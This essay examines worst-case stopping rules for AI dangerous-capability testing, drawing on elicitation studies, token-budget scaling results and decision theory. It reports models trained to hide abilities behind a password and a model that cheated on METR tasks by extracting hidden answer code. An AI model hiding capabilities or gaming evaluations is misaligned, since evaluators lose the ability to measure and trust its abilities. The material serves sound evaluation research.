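# Worst-case stopping rules for AI capability testing when no upper limit on hidden ability is credible

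## Capability testing, stopping rules and worst-case choice

Capability testing means finding out what an AI model can do, usually before its developer releases it. Developers and government institutes look mainly for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone to build a biological weapon. At some point they have to stop testing and either declare the model safe enough to release or hold it back. An evaluator who makes that decision by a worst-case stopping rule compares the options by the worst result that each could lead to. This seems prudent where a mistake would be very harmful. But if nobody can defend an upper limit on what more skilful users might get the model to do, an evaluator who follows such a rule seems bound either to go on testing without end or to refuse every model, whatever the tests show.

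### Elicitation and the decision to stop

How well a language model performs a task depends a good deal on how people use it. Its *latent capability* is what it could do if someone found the right prompts, tools, training or computing budget, whether or not it has ever done it. *Elicitation* means trying to get the model to show that capability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, describes the usual techniques. These include prompting the model to split a task into steps, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and sampling many answers and keeping the best. Testers also build scaffolds, programs that lead a model through repeated rounds of action and revision, and have several copies of a model criticise one another's work.

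A model that succeeds at a dangerous task has the ability to do it, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester hasn't found the way to bring it out. In its 2024 guidelines, the evaluation group METR (formerly ARC Evals) separated "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A spurious failure has an easy fix that has little to do with ability. For example, a bug may cut off the task instructions, or the model may decline on ethical grounds when a little further training would remove the refusal. A real failure has no obvious fix, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. According to the guidelines, better tooling that is laborious to find or build might overcome it.

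Computing budgets raise the same doubt. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed one simulated network attack until testers allowed it at least 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, concludes more generally that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a test configuration unless it comes with an account of how testers elicited them. The 2025 paper *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have also drawn new abilities out of models long after release. Its experiments use models trained to hide a capability until someone enters a password, so a tester who lacks the password and finds no other way to elicit the capability sees only a weak model.

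A model's *headroom* is the gap between the capability it has shown so far and its latent capability. The *danger threshold* is the level of capability above which release without further safeguards would be unacceptable. *Certifying* a model means declaring it below that threshold and releasing it, and *refusing* it means withholding it or treating it as dangerous. Evaluators do not know the headroom, so they cannot add it to the measured score and compare the total with the threshold. Instead, they keep trying to elicit more capability, and each attempt uses staff time and computing. AISI describes the resulting trade-off for cybersecurity tests, where too small a token budget leads to an underestimate of the model's capability and too large a budget uses tokens that add nothing to the estimate.

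Existing guidance asks testers to make a reasonable effort to find hidden abilities. Under ARC Evals' guidelines, testers work on a practice set of tasks until they have fixed every spurious failure. They must also have either addressed all the major types of failure, or fixed the five most important causes and found new types emerging. They may therefore stop while unfamiliar failures are still appearing. ARC Evals described its advice as informed guesswork, aimed only at abilities within reach of moderate effort. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and match it to the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. Neither standard quantifies the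 chance that a dangerous ability remains hidden.

Statistics has a more exact treatment of when to stop, which Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, traces to a wartime complaint. Early in 1943 Garret Schuyler, a US Navy captain, objected that statisticians wanted far too many rounds to compare two methods of firing naval shells, when a seasoned ordnance expert could see the answer after a few thousand or even a few hundred. That April the mathematician Abraham Wald responded with a test in which the experimenter chooses after each observation whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it or take another observation, so the length of the experiment depends on the results. A *stopping rule* for elicitation likewise specifies, after each result, whether to certify, refuse or try again.

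### Choosing by the worst case

A *prior* is the probability that someone gives to a possibility before seeing the evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability they give it afterward. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) illustrated the general problem with an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods after examining only a sample, because checking every item would cost too much. An inspector with a prior over the share of defective items can choose the procedure with the lowest average cost, which Wald called a Bayes solution.

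Wald doubted that statisticians usually have such a prior. For those without one he proposed the minimax rule, which is to choose the procedure whose greatest expected loss, across all possible states of the world, is smallest. If we count payoffs instead of losses, this becomes *maximin*, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He defended the rule by comparing the problem to a game in which Nature picks the state and the statistician picks the procedure. He granted that Nature does not wish to do harm, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as though it did, since the statistician cannot see Nature's choice.

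Wald defined the worst case within a class of probability distributions that he took as given in the statement of the problem. He added that in most problems this class excludes many mathematically possible distributions. The inspector can easily specify the class, since the share of defectives must lie between zero and one and the sampling method fixes everything else. An evaluator of AI models has no comparable description of all the ways an ability might stay hidden.

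Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, extended maximin to people who have some idea of the probabilities but cannot settle on a single figure. They began with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, and no single probability for the second urn can explain that preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed that people hold a set of priors and value each bet at its lowest expected utility over the set. Suppose that a bet pays $100, that its owner values money in proportion to the amount, and that the chance of winning from the unknown urn is between 0.3 and 0.7. The bet is then worth $30, compared with $50 for the same bet on the known urn. If the owner will not rule out any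 mixture, the bet on the unknown urn is worth nothing.

In symbols, an option *f* is at least as good as an option *g* when

min E_P(u(f)) ≥ min E_P(u(g)),

where u measures utility, E_P is the average under the probability distribution P, and both minima run over the same set of distributions C. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses in this way. The distinctive axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. The theorem does not supply a reason for holding a large set or a small one, since C comes from the preferences of the person choosing.

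An *ambiguity set* here is the set of probability distributions that the evaluator is not willing to exclude, and it is a *vacuous set* if it excludes nothing. The *worst-case posterior* is the highest probability of danger that any distribution in the set gives after the evidence. The *minimax regret* rule, which is closely related to maximin, is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best choice in hindsight.

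A *precautionary rule* requires protective action unless someone has ruled out serious harm, and it can be applied without probabilities. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has a similar clause, under which developers will often have to adopt at least state-of-the-art measures unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with less advanced ones. The clause governs the quality of the safety work and does not forbid release. A rule that attached the same condition to release would be much stricter.

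### A numerical model

A small model makes the consequences of these rules easy to compute. An AI model is either safe or dangerous, with prior probability π of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, each elicitation attempt reveals this with probability p, the *detection rate*, independently of the other attempts. If it is safe, no attempt ever raises a false alarm. After n attempts the evaluator certifies or refuses. The losses, in arbitrary units, are these:

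| Decision | Model is dangerous | Model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Certify | L = 1,000 | 0 |
| Refuse | R = 100 | R = 100 |

Each attempt adds c = 0.1 to the loss. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, analysed the general form of this problem, in which a person can either stop and act or gather more information, and both gathering information and acting wrongly add to the loss.

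One success proves the model dangerous, and the evaluator then refuses. After n failures and no success, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of danger as

q = π(1 − p)^n / (π(1 − p)^n + 1 − π).

Certifying at that point has an expected loss of 1,000q, while refusing has a loss of 100. Certifying therefore has the lower expected loss when q is below R/L, or 0.1.

Suppose the evaluator knows that π = 0.2 and p = 0.1. Without any tests, the expected loss would be 200 from certifying and 100 from refusing, so the evaluator would refuse. The posterior falls to 0.107 after seven failed attempts and to 0.097 after eight, at which point certifying has the lower expected loss.

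Further testing is still worthwhile. One more attempt exposes a dangerous model with probability pq, and each exposure reduces the loss by 900, the difference between certifying a dangerous model and refusing it. Each attempt adds 0.1 to the loss, so another is worthwhile as long as 900pq is greater than 0.1, which here means q above 0.00111. The posterior first falls below that level after 52 failures. The best rule is therefore to refuse at the first success and to certify after 52 failures in a row. Its expected loss is about 25.1, of which 19.9 comes from refusing dangerous models that the tests expose, 4.4 from testing and 0.8 from certifying dangerous models that the tests miss. Refusing at once would give a loss of 100.

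This evaluator decides based on the test results. It certifies about four models in five and detects the hidden ability in the rest. Its rule also depends on how hard the ability is to detect. With a detection rate of 0.01, the evaluator needs 309 failures before certifying, and the expected cost rises to 54.7. With a rate of 0.001, even the best plan that could end in certification costs about 175, so the evaluator refuses to certify without testing at all.

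That last refusal results from the cost of testing, not from excessive caution. If an attempt cost 0.001 instead of 0.1, the same evaluator would test, and would certify after about 5,400 failures.

### The argument in three premises

The case against worst-case stopping rules starts from the fact that a real evaluator, unlike the one in these examples, does not know the detection rate. The rate depends on whether the attempts resemble the technique that would bring out the ability, which may not exist yet.

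1. The ambiguity set contains dangerous models that are arbitrarily hard to detect. However small a detection rate one names, the set includes a distribution with a smaller one, and with a prior probability of danger that stays at some fixed level, such as 0.2.
2. Failed attempts cannot exclude these models. A dangerous model gets through n attempts undetected with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million, it gets through a thousand attempts with probability 0.999, and a safe model gets through them with probability 1. A thousand failures hardly distinguish the two.
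3. The evaluator ranks the options only by their worst case over the ambiguity set.

If all three hold, then for any number of failures the set contains a distribution under which those failures are almost uninformative, and the evaluator must choose as if that distribution were the true one. The stopping rule is therefore *degenerate*, meaning it either gives the same recommendation whatever the test results or never gives one. Cheaper testing helped in the example with a known rate of 0.001, but it does not help here because no finite number of attempts is enough for every detection rate in the set.

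Manski describes rules of this kind in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*. He calls a rule data-invariant if it assigns everyone the same treatment whatever a trial shows. In his example, a planner knows how often an existing treatment succeeds and runs a trial of a new one. If the planner thinks the new treatment could be worse, maximin keeps everyone on the old one, however well the trial goes. Manski also quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who made the objection in general terms in 1951. Savage called the minimax rule "ultra-pessimistic" and said it can leave a person acting as if in complete ignorance, however much relevant experimentation they have done.

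The first premise holds if every detection rate p above zero remains possible, even when the evaluator is certain that π is exactly 0.2 and that attempts are independent and never raise false alarms. It therefore assumes less than it may seem to, and does not require a vacuous set. It is also the premise most open to dispute, because the argument as it stands would not apply to an evaluator who could defend even a very low minimum for p. The second premise follows from the first by arithmetic. The third is a choice of decision criterion, which an evaluator can decline to make.

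In this model, no finite series of tests justifies certifying, because the worst-case posterior stays above 0.1 and certifying has a lower expected loss than refusing only below that level. This result does not depend on infinite stakes. Some arguments about catastrophe break down because an infinite loss outweighs everything else at any probability above zero. Here, the worst decision carries a loss of 1,000, only ten times the loss from refusing, and every finite series of tests adds a finite loss.

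## What it means for hidden ability to have no credible upper limit

The argument's first premise concerns dangerous models that are arbitrarily hard to detect. People more often express the worry in terms of ability, saying that a model's latent capability is "unbounded", which can mean at least four things. To tell them apart, suppose an evaluator measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, in hours of skilled human work. The longest task the model has completed so far would take a skilled person 14 hours, and the evaluator has set the danger threshold at 40 hours.

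| Claim | What it would mean in the example |
|---|---|
| Ability is infinite | No task is too long for the model |
| Ability is finite, but nobody knows the limit | The model fails beyond some length, which could be 15 hours or 5,000 |
| The limit is known but lies above the danger threshold | The model fails beyond 60 hours |
| Ability has a limit at a fixed computing budget, but not across budgets | With 50 million tokens the model fails beyond 20 hours, but larger budgets extend its reach, and nobody can say where this ends |

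Hardly anyone needs to claim that ability is infinite. An infinite measurement is possible but would mean little. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the *time horizon* as the task length at which a model's chance of success falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures and finds where it crosses that level. If a model succeeded at most tasks of every length, the curve might never cross 50%, and the horizon would have no finite value even though the longest task in the test was finite.

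The argument against worst-case rules works under any of the four claims. In the numerical model, certifying a dangerous model costs 1,000 whether its latent capability is 41 hours or 41,000. If K stands for latent capability and T for the danger threshold, then

expected loss from certifying = 1,000 × P(K > T),

and it makes no difference how far above T the ability might lie. An evaluator who could prove that the model fails at everything beyond 60 hours would have a sound upper limit and no use for it. A proven limit of 39 hours would make P(K > T) zero, and the evaluator could certify without another test. "No credible upper limit" therefore has to mean no credible limit at or below the danger threshold. The argument needs only some level above 40 hours, perhaps 45, that the evaluator cannot exclude.

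How probable that level must be to justify refusing certification depends on the version of the worst-case rule. An evaluator who compares worst expected losses refuses only if the worst-case posterior is above 0.1. If the evaluator could justify an upper limit of 0.01 on that posterior, certifying would have the lower expected loss even though danger remained possible. An evaluator who compares worst outcomes and ignores probabilities refuses if danger is possible at all.

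A minimum detection rate would also block the argument, but it is different from a limit on ability. It makes each failed attempt to detect hidden ability count as evidence, while leaving open whether the model is safe.

### How measured ability grows with the budget

Some of the clearest evidence on token budgets comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), Folkerts, Payne and colleagues tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, one requiring a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each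 tenfold increase added about the same amount. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get these gains.

The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps on the corporate network. On the industrial range, even the most recent models at the time averaged fewer than two of the seven steps. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) mention in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, later became the first to complete both ranges. Because this progress came from a newer model, it does not show how far the earlier models would have got with more tokens.

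Shorter tasks show the effect of the budget within a single model. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular each reran some of their private hacking tests with much larger budgets than usual. In AISI's tests, every doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. If a tester stops each attempt at 10 million tokens, the detection rate on those tasks is close to zero, and repeating the attempt helps little.

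Before November 2025, extra tokens rarely made much difference in such tests. Many models soon lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake, and their success rates levelled off early, so evaluators had some reason to treat a modest token budget as enough. Newer models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the typical ones, so a budget that had been enough for earlier models was too small for them.

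AISI later expressed the same effect in time horizons, using a success rate of 80%. For the strongest models on its hacking tasks, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If the danger threshold were eight hours, these models would fall below it at the smaller budget and above it at the larger one. The trend in time horizons among models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An evaluator who tests at a small budget may therefore underestimate both the current model and its successors.

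The way McFadyen and colleagues construct their curves shows why a score of this kind is a lower bound. For N runs, the score at a budget of t tokens is

S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t),

where sᵢ is the best score that run i reaches, κᵢ is the number of tokens it has used when it first reaches that score, and 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals one if this happens within the budget and zero otherwise. Once a run has succeeded, its success counts at every larger budget, so the curve can only rise or stay level. Wherever the evaluator stops, the score is at most what the same runs would reach if they continued. If the curve is still climbing at that point, the evaluator also has good reason to think that the score is too low.

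This method counts a task as solved if any of the model's answers is correct, even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The curves are thus lower bounds on what someone who can recognise a correct answer could get from the model, though someone who can't might get less than the curves show.

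### Where the curves flatten

The main experiment in the same study tested six models (three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI) on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model attempted every task ten times. In five of those runs it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other five it learned only that the answer had been saved. Budgets ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per run. When the record of a run grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if a second model judged at least three answers in a row to be equivalent.

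The researchers compared the final scores with those at the budgets that published evaluations typically use. Where published budgets covered a range, they used the highest as the starting point. The last column below shows each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget increased, which is what a tenfold increase would add at the same rate.

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
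|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

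The gains on the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, are small compared with the improvement of about 25% on software tasks in AISI's own summary of this research, because the figures cover different ranges of token budgets. AISI measured the improvement from 1 million to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues started at 7.3 million for TerminalBench, after most of that increase, and at 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, above AISI's range. Extra tokens therefore help a good deal with software tasks, but the more generous published evaluations already capture most of the benefit.

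The gain on TerminalBench was small largely because the budget grew by little more than a third. The figure of 9.2 is a rough extrapolation from a short stretch of the curve, but all six models were still improving when they reached the limit of 10 million tokens. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro came closer to a plateau, rising only 0.3 points when the budget nearly doubled.

In an experiment on twelve problems from the FrontierMath benchmark, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving at larger budgets. Twelve problems are thin evidence, but an evaluator still could not safely assume that a budget at which older models had stopped improving would be enough for a new one.

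HealthBench gives the strongest evidence for a limit. All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and a budget 625 times as large added almost nothing. However, few runs came close to using that budget. Without feedback, every run ended because the model had begun to repeat itself. The result shows that the models soon ran out of new answers under this set-up, but not what they would do if someone found a way to keep them working productively.

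Dividing the tokens differently also changed the HealthBench result. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones with the same total token budget, counting a task as passed if any answer scored above a fixed mark. The pass rate rose from 50% with one run to 78% with ten. A user would still have to pick out the good answer, which is hard in medicine, but the comparison shows that a plateau in one kind of attempt may not apply to another.

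AISI explains these differences by saying that more computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an exploit. Earlier studies that METR quotes in a 2026 review of capability measures fit this explanation. Kapoor and colleagues reported that AlphaCode, a system for programming problems, solved almost none on the first try, over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million. Brown and colleagues found that when no automatic check could identify the right answer, the benefit of drawing more answers levelled off after several hundred.

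An upper limit may therefore be easier to defend for some dangerous abilities than for others. A hacker can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked, and the curves kept rising on the hacking tests, among others. Feedback from a laboratory experiment can take weeks, so a model helping with biological work may run out of useful things to do much sooner. But none of these benchmarks measured such work, and the evidence from HealthBench is at best indirect.

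In November 2025 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks, where results are easy to check, with up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget until then. The gains beyond 5 million tokens were modest, and METR concluded that more tokens were unlikely to help the models it had tested on these tasks. The steady rise on the cyber ranges is therefore not a general law of model behaviour, and an evaluator has to establish how performance changes with the token budget for each model and kind of task.

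### Whether fixed weights and a fixed budget imply a limit

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. If the weights, prompt and tools are fixed and the model may write only a certain number of tokens, it can produce only finitely many outputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10^5,000 possible outputs of the full length. One of the possible outputs must be at least as good as all the others, so the model's ability within that token limit has an upper limit.

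Counting a model's possible outputs shows that its ability is finite at a fixed budget, but this limit is far too high to show that ability stays below the danger threshold. The possible outputs include every text of the permitted length, and therefore the correct instructions for any attack short enough to fit. The weights determine how likely the model is to produce each text, and evaluators learn about those likelihoods mainly by testing.

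A more useful limit might come from the number of tokens that long tasks require. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 METR software tasks, AISI looked for the successful run that used the fewest tokens. Even these runs used more tokens on tasks that take people longer, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task and billions for a week of work. If each kind of work really requires a minimum number of tokens, a model limited to 50 million could not do a week's work, however cleverly someone prompted it.

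The observed minimum is the fewest tokens any tested model has needed so far, and a more efficient model could need fewer. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models used fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve on four of six benchmarks. AISI expects that the minimum may fall as models improve and notes wide variation around the trend. An evaluator could reasonably use the relationship to estimate which tasks are out of reach, but to set a firm limit, they would also need to know how much more efficient the new model could be.

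Even a firm limit at 50 million tokens would apply only to people who stay within that budget. At AISI's prices in early 2026, an average run that long cost about $10. Increasing the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, had lengthened the time horizon about sevenfold. If another twentyfold increase had the same effect, a billion tokens would extend the horizon from 14 hours to about 98, for around $200 a run. Nobody has established that the trend continues that far, but budgets of this size are already in use. AISI cites an exercise by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on it and made progress that would have taken an engineer weeks.

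A developer that runs the model on its own computers can cap the tokens in each session, but a user can get around the cap by saving the results of one session and continuing in another, much as the models in AISI's tests continued from their own summaries. A developer that publishes the weights controls neither the budget nor further training. In either case, whether an upper limit on ability at a fixed budget is low enough depends on how much the people who might misuse the model would spend, which tests of the model cannot measure.

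### METR's attempts to set an upper limit

METR has looked for upper limits in several of its evaluations, with mixed success. In September 2024 it found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini did no better than the best public model it had already examined, but it reported that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". In April 2025 it tested two later OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, with little time and only simple scaffolds. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR expected more elicitation to produce higher scores. METR added that testing capabilities before release is not enough by itself to manage risk.

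METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 set an upper limit on how long the time horizon of OpenAI's models could become within six months. METR measured the model's time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes for 50% success. It then estimated a range of growth rates from past models and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had held similarly capable models internally for some time before release. A value near the top of the resulting range gave a horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, which it still considered too low for the catastrophic risks it was examining.

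METR's limit directly answers the claim that no evaluator can defend one below the danger threshold, and others can check the method behind it. But the limit depends on the past trend in AI progress and on information from OpenAI, as well as on the tests. For example, OpenAI stated that it had told METR of any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically, and METR did not verify this independently. METR also wrote that it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend. An evaluator who decides by the worst case has to consider such a break unless there is a reason to exclude it.

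By spring 2026 METR's tasks were becoming too short to measure the strongest models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported METR's finding that the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, and METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. This result did not refute the limit from November, which covered only OpenAI's models. But METR could no longer use its tests to clearly distinguish a model just above the 20-hour level from one far above it.

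A successful run usually gives a secure lower bound on ability, but in the evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even the lower bound depended on what the evaluators accepted as success. METR (2026) found that the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted those attempts as failures, as it usually does, the time horizon was 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

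METR nevertheless judged that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which together suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The judgement may well have been sound, but it rested largely on evidence other than METR's own attempts at elicitation. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR now proposes to supplement capability tests by examining incidents inside AI companies, whether a company's own AI agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

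## Why failed attempts do not lower the worst case

Bayes' rule makes the argument's second premise exact. In terms of odds, the probability of danger q after n failed attempts satisfies

q / (1 − q) = π / (1 − π) × (1 − p)^n,

where π is the prior probability of danger and p is the detection rate. Each failure multiplies the odds of danger by 1 − p. With a detection rate of 0.1, every failed attempt takes a tenth off the odds. With a rate of one in a billion, it takes off a billionth.

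For an evaluator who starts with a 10% probability of danger, the formula gives these posteriors:

| Detection rate | After 1,000 failures | After 1 million failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9% | effectively 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 9.99% | 3.9% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10.00% | 9.99% |

Along each row, the probability falls towards zero as failures accumulate. Down each column, it climbs back towards 10% as the detection rate shrinks. An evaluator who knew the rate could therefore say in advance how many failures would be enough. One who doesn't know it can pick any number of attempts, however large, and some rate will still leave the posterior as close to 10% as anyone likes. If the ambiguity set contains every rate above zero, the worst-case posterior is 10% before testing and 10% after a million failures. (Strictly, no single rate gives exactly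 10%, which is the limit as the rate approaches zero.)

The distribution that produces the worst case changes as testing continues. A posterior of 9.9% requires a detection rate of about 1 in 9,000 after a hundred failures, and about 1 in 90 million after a million failures. Enough testing makes any particular rate an unlikely explanation for the failures, but there are always smaller rates that could still explain them.

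Meanwhile, the lowest posterior in the set drops to zero after the first failed attempt, because the set also includes dangerous models that nearly every attempt would expose. The evaluator began with a probability of exactly 10% and now has a range from zero to 10%.

Failed attempts leave the upper probability of danger unchanged because the evaluator takes the worst case over all detection rates, not merely because the rate is uncertain. An evaluator with a single prior for the rate does learn from failures, though how quickly depends heavily on the prior. If the prior is spread evenly between zero and one, a dangerous model gets through n attempts undetected with probability 1/(n + 1), and a thousand failures lower the probability of danger from 10% to about 0.01%. If the prior is instead spread evenly over the orders of magnitude from one in a billion to one, a thousand failures lower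 the probability from 10% to only 6.6%, and a million lower it to 3.3%.

### The same result in software reliability

Engineers faced this problem in safety-critical software, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, asked how confident an assessor can become that a program is perfect, meaning it will never fail in its operating environment. A perfect program corresponds to a safe AI model, an imperfect program's failure rate to the detection rate, and a test the program passes to a failed elicitation attempt.

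The assessor in their analysis states only two beliefs: the probability π that the program is imperfect, and the probability x that its failure rate is at least some level y. The remaining probability, π − x, belongs to failure rates between zero and y, and the assessor does not say how it is distributed there. In the worst case, all of it lies just above zero, where tests have almost no chance of finding a fault. After n tests without a failure, the worst-case probability of imperfection is

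(π − x + x(1 − y)^n) / (1 − x + x(1 − y)^n).

If π is 10%, x is 5% and y is one in a thousand, a thousand clean tests lower this probability to 7.1%. A hundred thousand lower it to 5.3%, and even unlimited testing would not lower it further. The tests eliminate the 5% the assessor had assigned to detectable faults but barely change the rest. If x is zero, the probability stays at π.

Zhao and colleagues called this result disappointing. They thought a reasonable assessor would reject the extreme distributions that produce it, and that ruling out very small failure rates would give test results much more weight.

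*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a general method in which the assessor updates every prior that fits the stated beliefs and reports the worst posterior. As those beliefs come closer to specifying a complete prior, the worst-case answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

Evaluators of AI models can use the same formula, with x as the part of the danger that they can justify treating as reasonably easy to detect. In the argument against worst-case rules, x is zero. The two cases are mathematically close, but reliability testers try to choose tests that represent ordinary use, while people who want to misuse an AI model may look for the prompts and tools that evaluators missed.

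### When the prior is unknown as well

So far the evaluator has had a fixed prior probability of danger. If that prior could be anything from zero to one, the worst-case posterior stays at 1, even when the evaluator knows the detection rate. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of exposing a dangerous model, and twenty attempts fail. Someone who started with a 0.999999999 probability of danger would still put it at about 99.9%, and a higher prior would give a higher posterior.

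The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* proves this. Priors of zero and one do not change, and because the posterior changes continuously with the prior, every value in between is also the posterior for some prior. So if the priors cover the whole range from zero to one, the posteriors still cover it after any evidence that is possible under both hypotheses. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

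The statistician Peter Walley, who developed a general theory of sets of probabilities, accepted the result without concern. He considered complete ignorance a trivial state of mind and did not expect a model of it to be very useful in practice. According to Walley, nearly vacuous priors can still lead to reasonable conclusions. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) likewise argues that belief inertia does not affect a large class of imprecise beliefs.

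The numerical model supports them when the test's detection rate is known. If the prior probability of danger could be anything up to 99% and the detection rate is 0.1, a hundred failed attempts lower the worst-case posterior to about 0.3%. But if the detection rate could be arbitrarily small, the worst-case posterior stays at 99%. Excluding extreme priors therefore solves Walley's problem, but not the problem of having no lower limit on the detection rate.

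Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, showed that even beliefs just short of complete ignorance can prevent learning when the evidence is imperfect. In their example, a person's state of health is a *latent variable*, meaning that nobody observes it directly. The investigator doesn't know what share of the population is ill and has a set of priors for that share. Under *near-ignorance*, each prior describes the population in some detail, but together they allow the next person's probability of illness to be anything from zero to one.

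If the investigator could see each person's health directly, then under a common version of the model, observing a hundred healthy people would lower the highest probability that the next person is ill from 100% to about 1%. If the investigator sees only the results of a medical test that sometimes misses an illness, the highest probability stays at 100% after any number of negative results, even if the test misses only one illness in a million.

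This happens because the set of priors includes some that give almost all their probability to nearly everyone being ill. Under such a prior, a hundred negative results mean that the test was wrong a hundred times. That is extremely improbable, but a prior that favors widespread illness strongly enough outweighs it. Piatti and colleagues proved that an investigator who begins in complete ignorance about a quantity stays ignorant of it if the observed data have a positive probability under every possible population and that probability varies continuously. They also proved that, in the version of near-ignorance described here, the highest probability that the next person is ill falls only after a result that an ill person could never produce.

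A failed elicitation attempt does not lower the worst case, because an attempt can fail on a dangerous model whenever the detection rate is below 1. A successful attempt proves that a model is dangerous and can raise the minimum probability that the next one is dangerous.

The medical setting differs from capability testing in two ways. Piatti and colleagues studied many people who each take a test, so the nearest equivalent is an institute that tests a thousand AI models to predict the next one, not an evaluator who tests one model a thousand times. They also assumed that the test's error rates were known, and found that ignorance about the population could still prevent learning. An evaluator who can defend a 10% prior doesn't have that ignorance, but still cannot lower the worst case if the detection rate is unrestricted.

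Piatti and colleagues concluded that investigators need to start from stronger beliefs than near-ignorance. Their proof does not establish which stronger beliefs an evaluator of AI models would be justified in holding.

### Lower bounds without upper bounds

A related difficulty appears in ordinary statistics, without any priors. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) studied features such as the number of peaks in a probability distribution. A large enough sample can justify 95% confidence that the distribution has at least three peaks, but in general no sample can justify the same confidence that it has at most three without further assumptions about the distribution.

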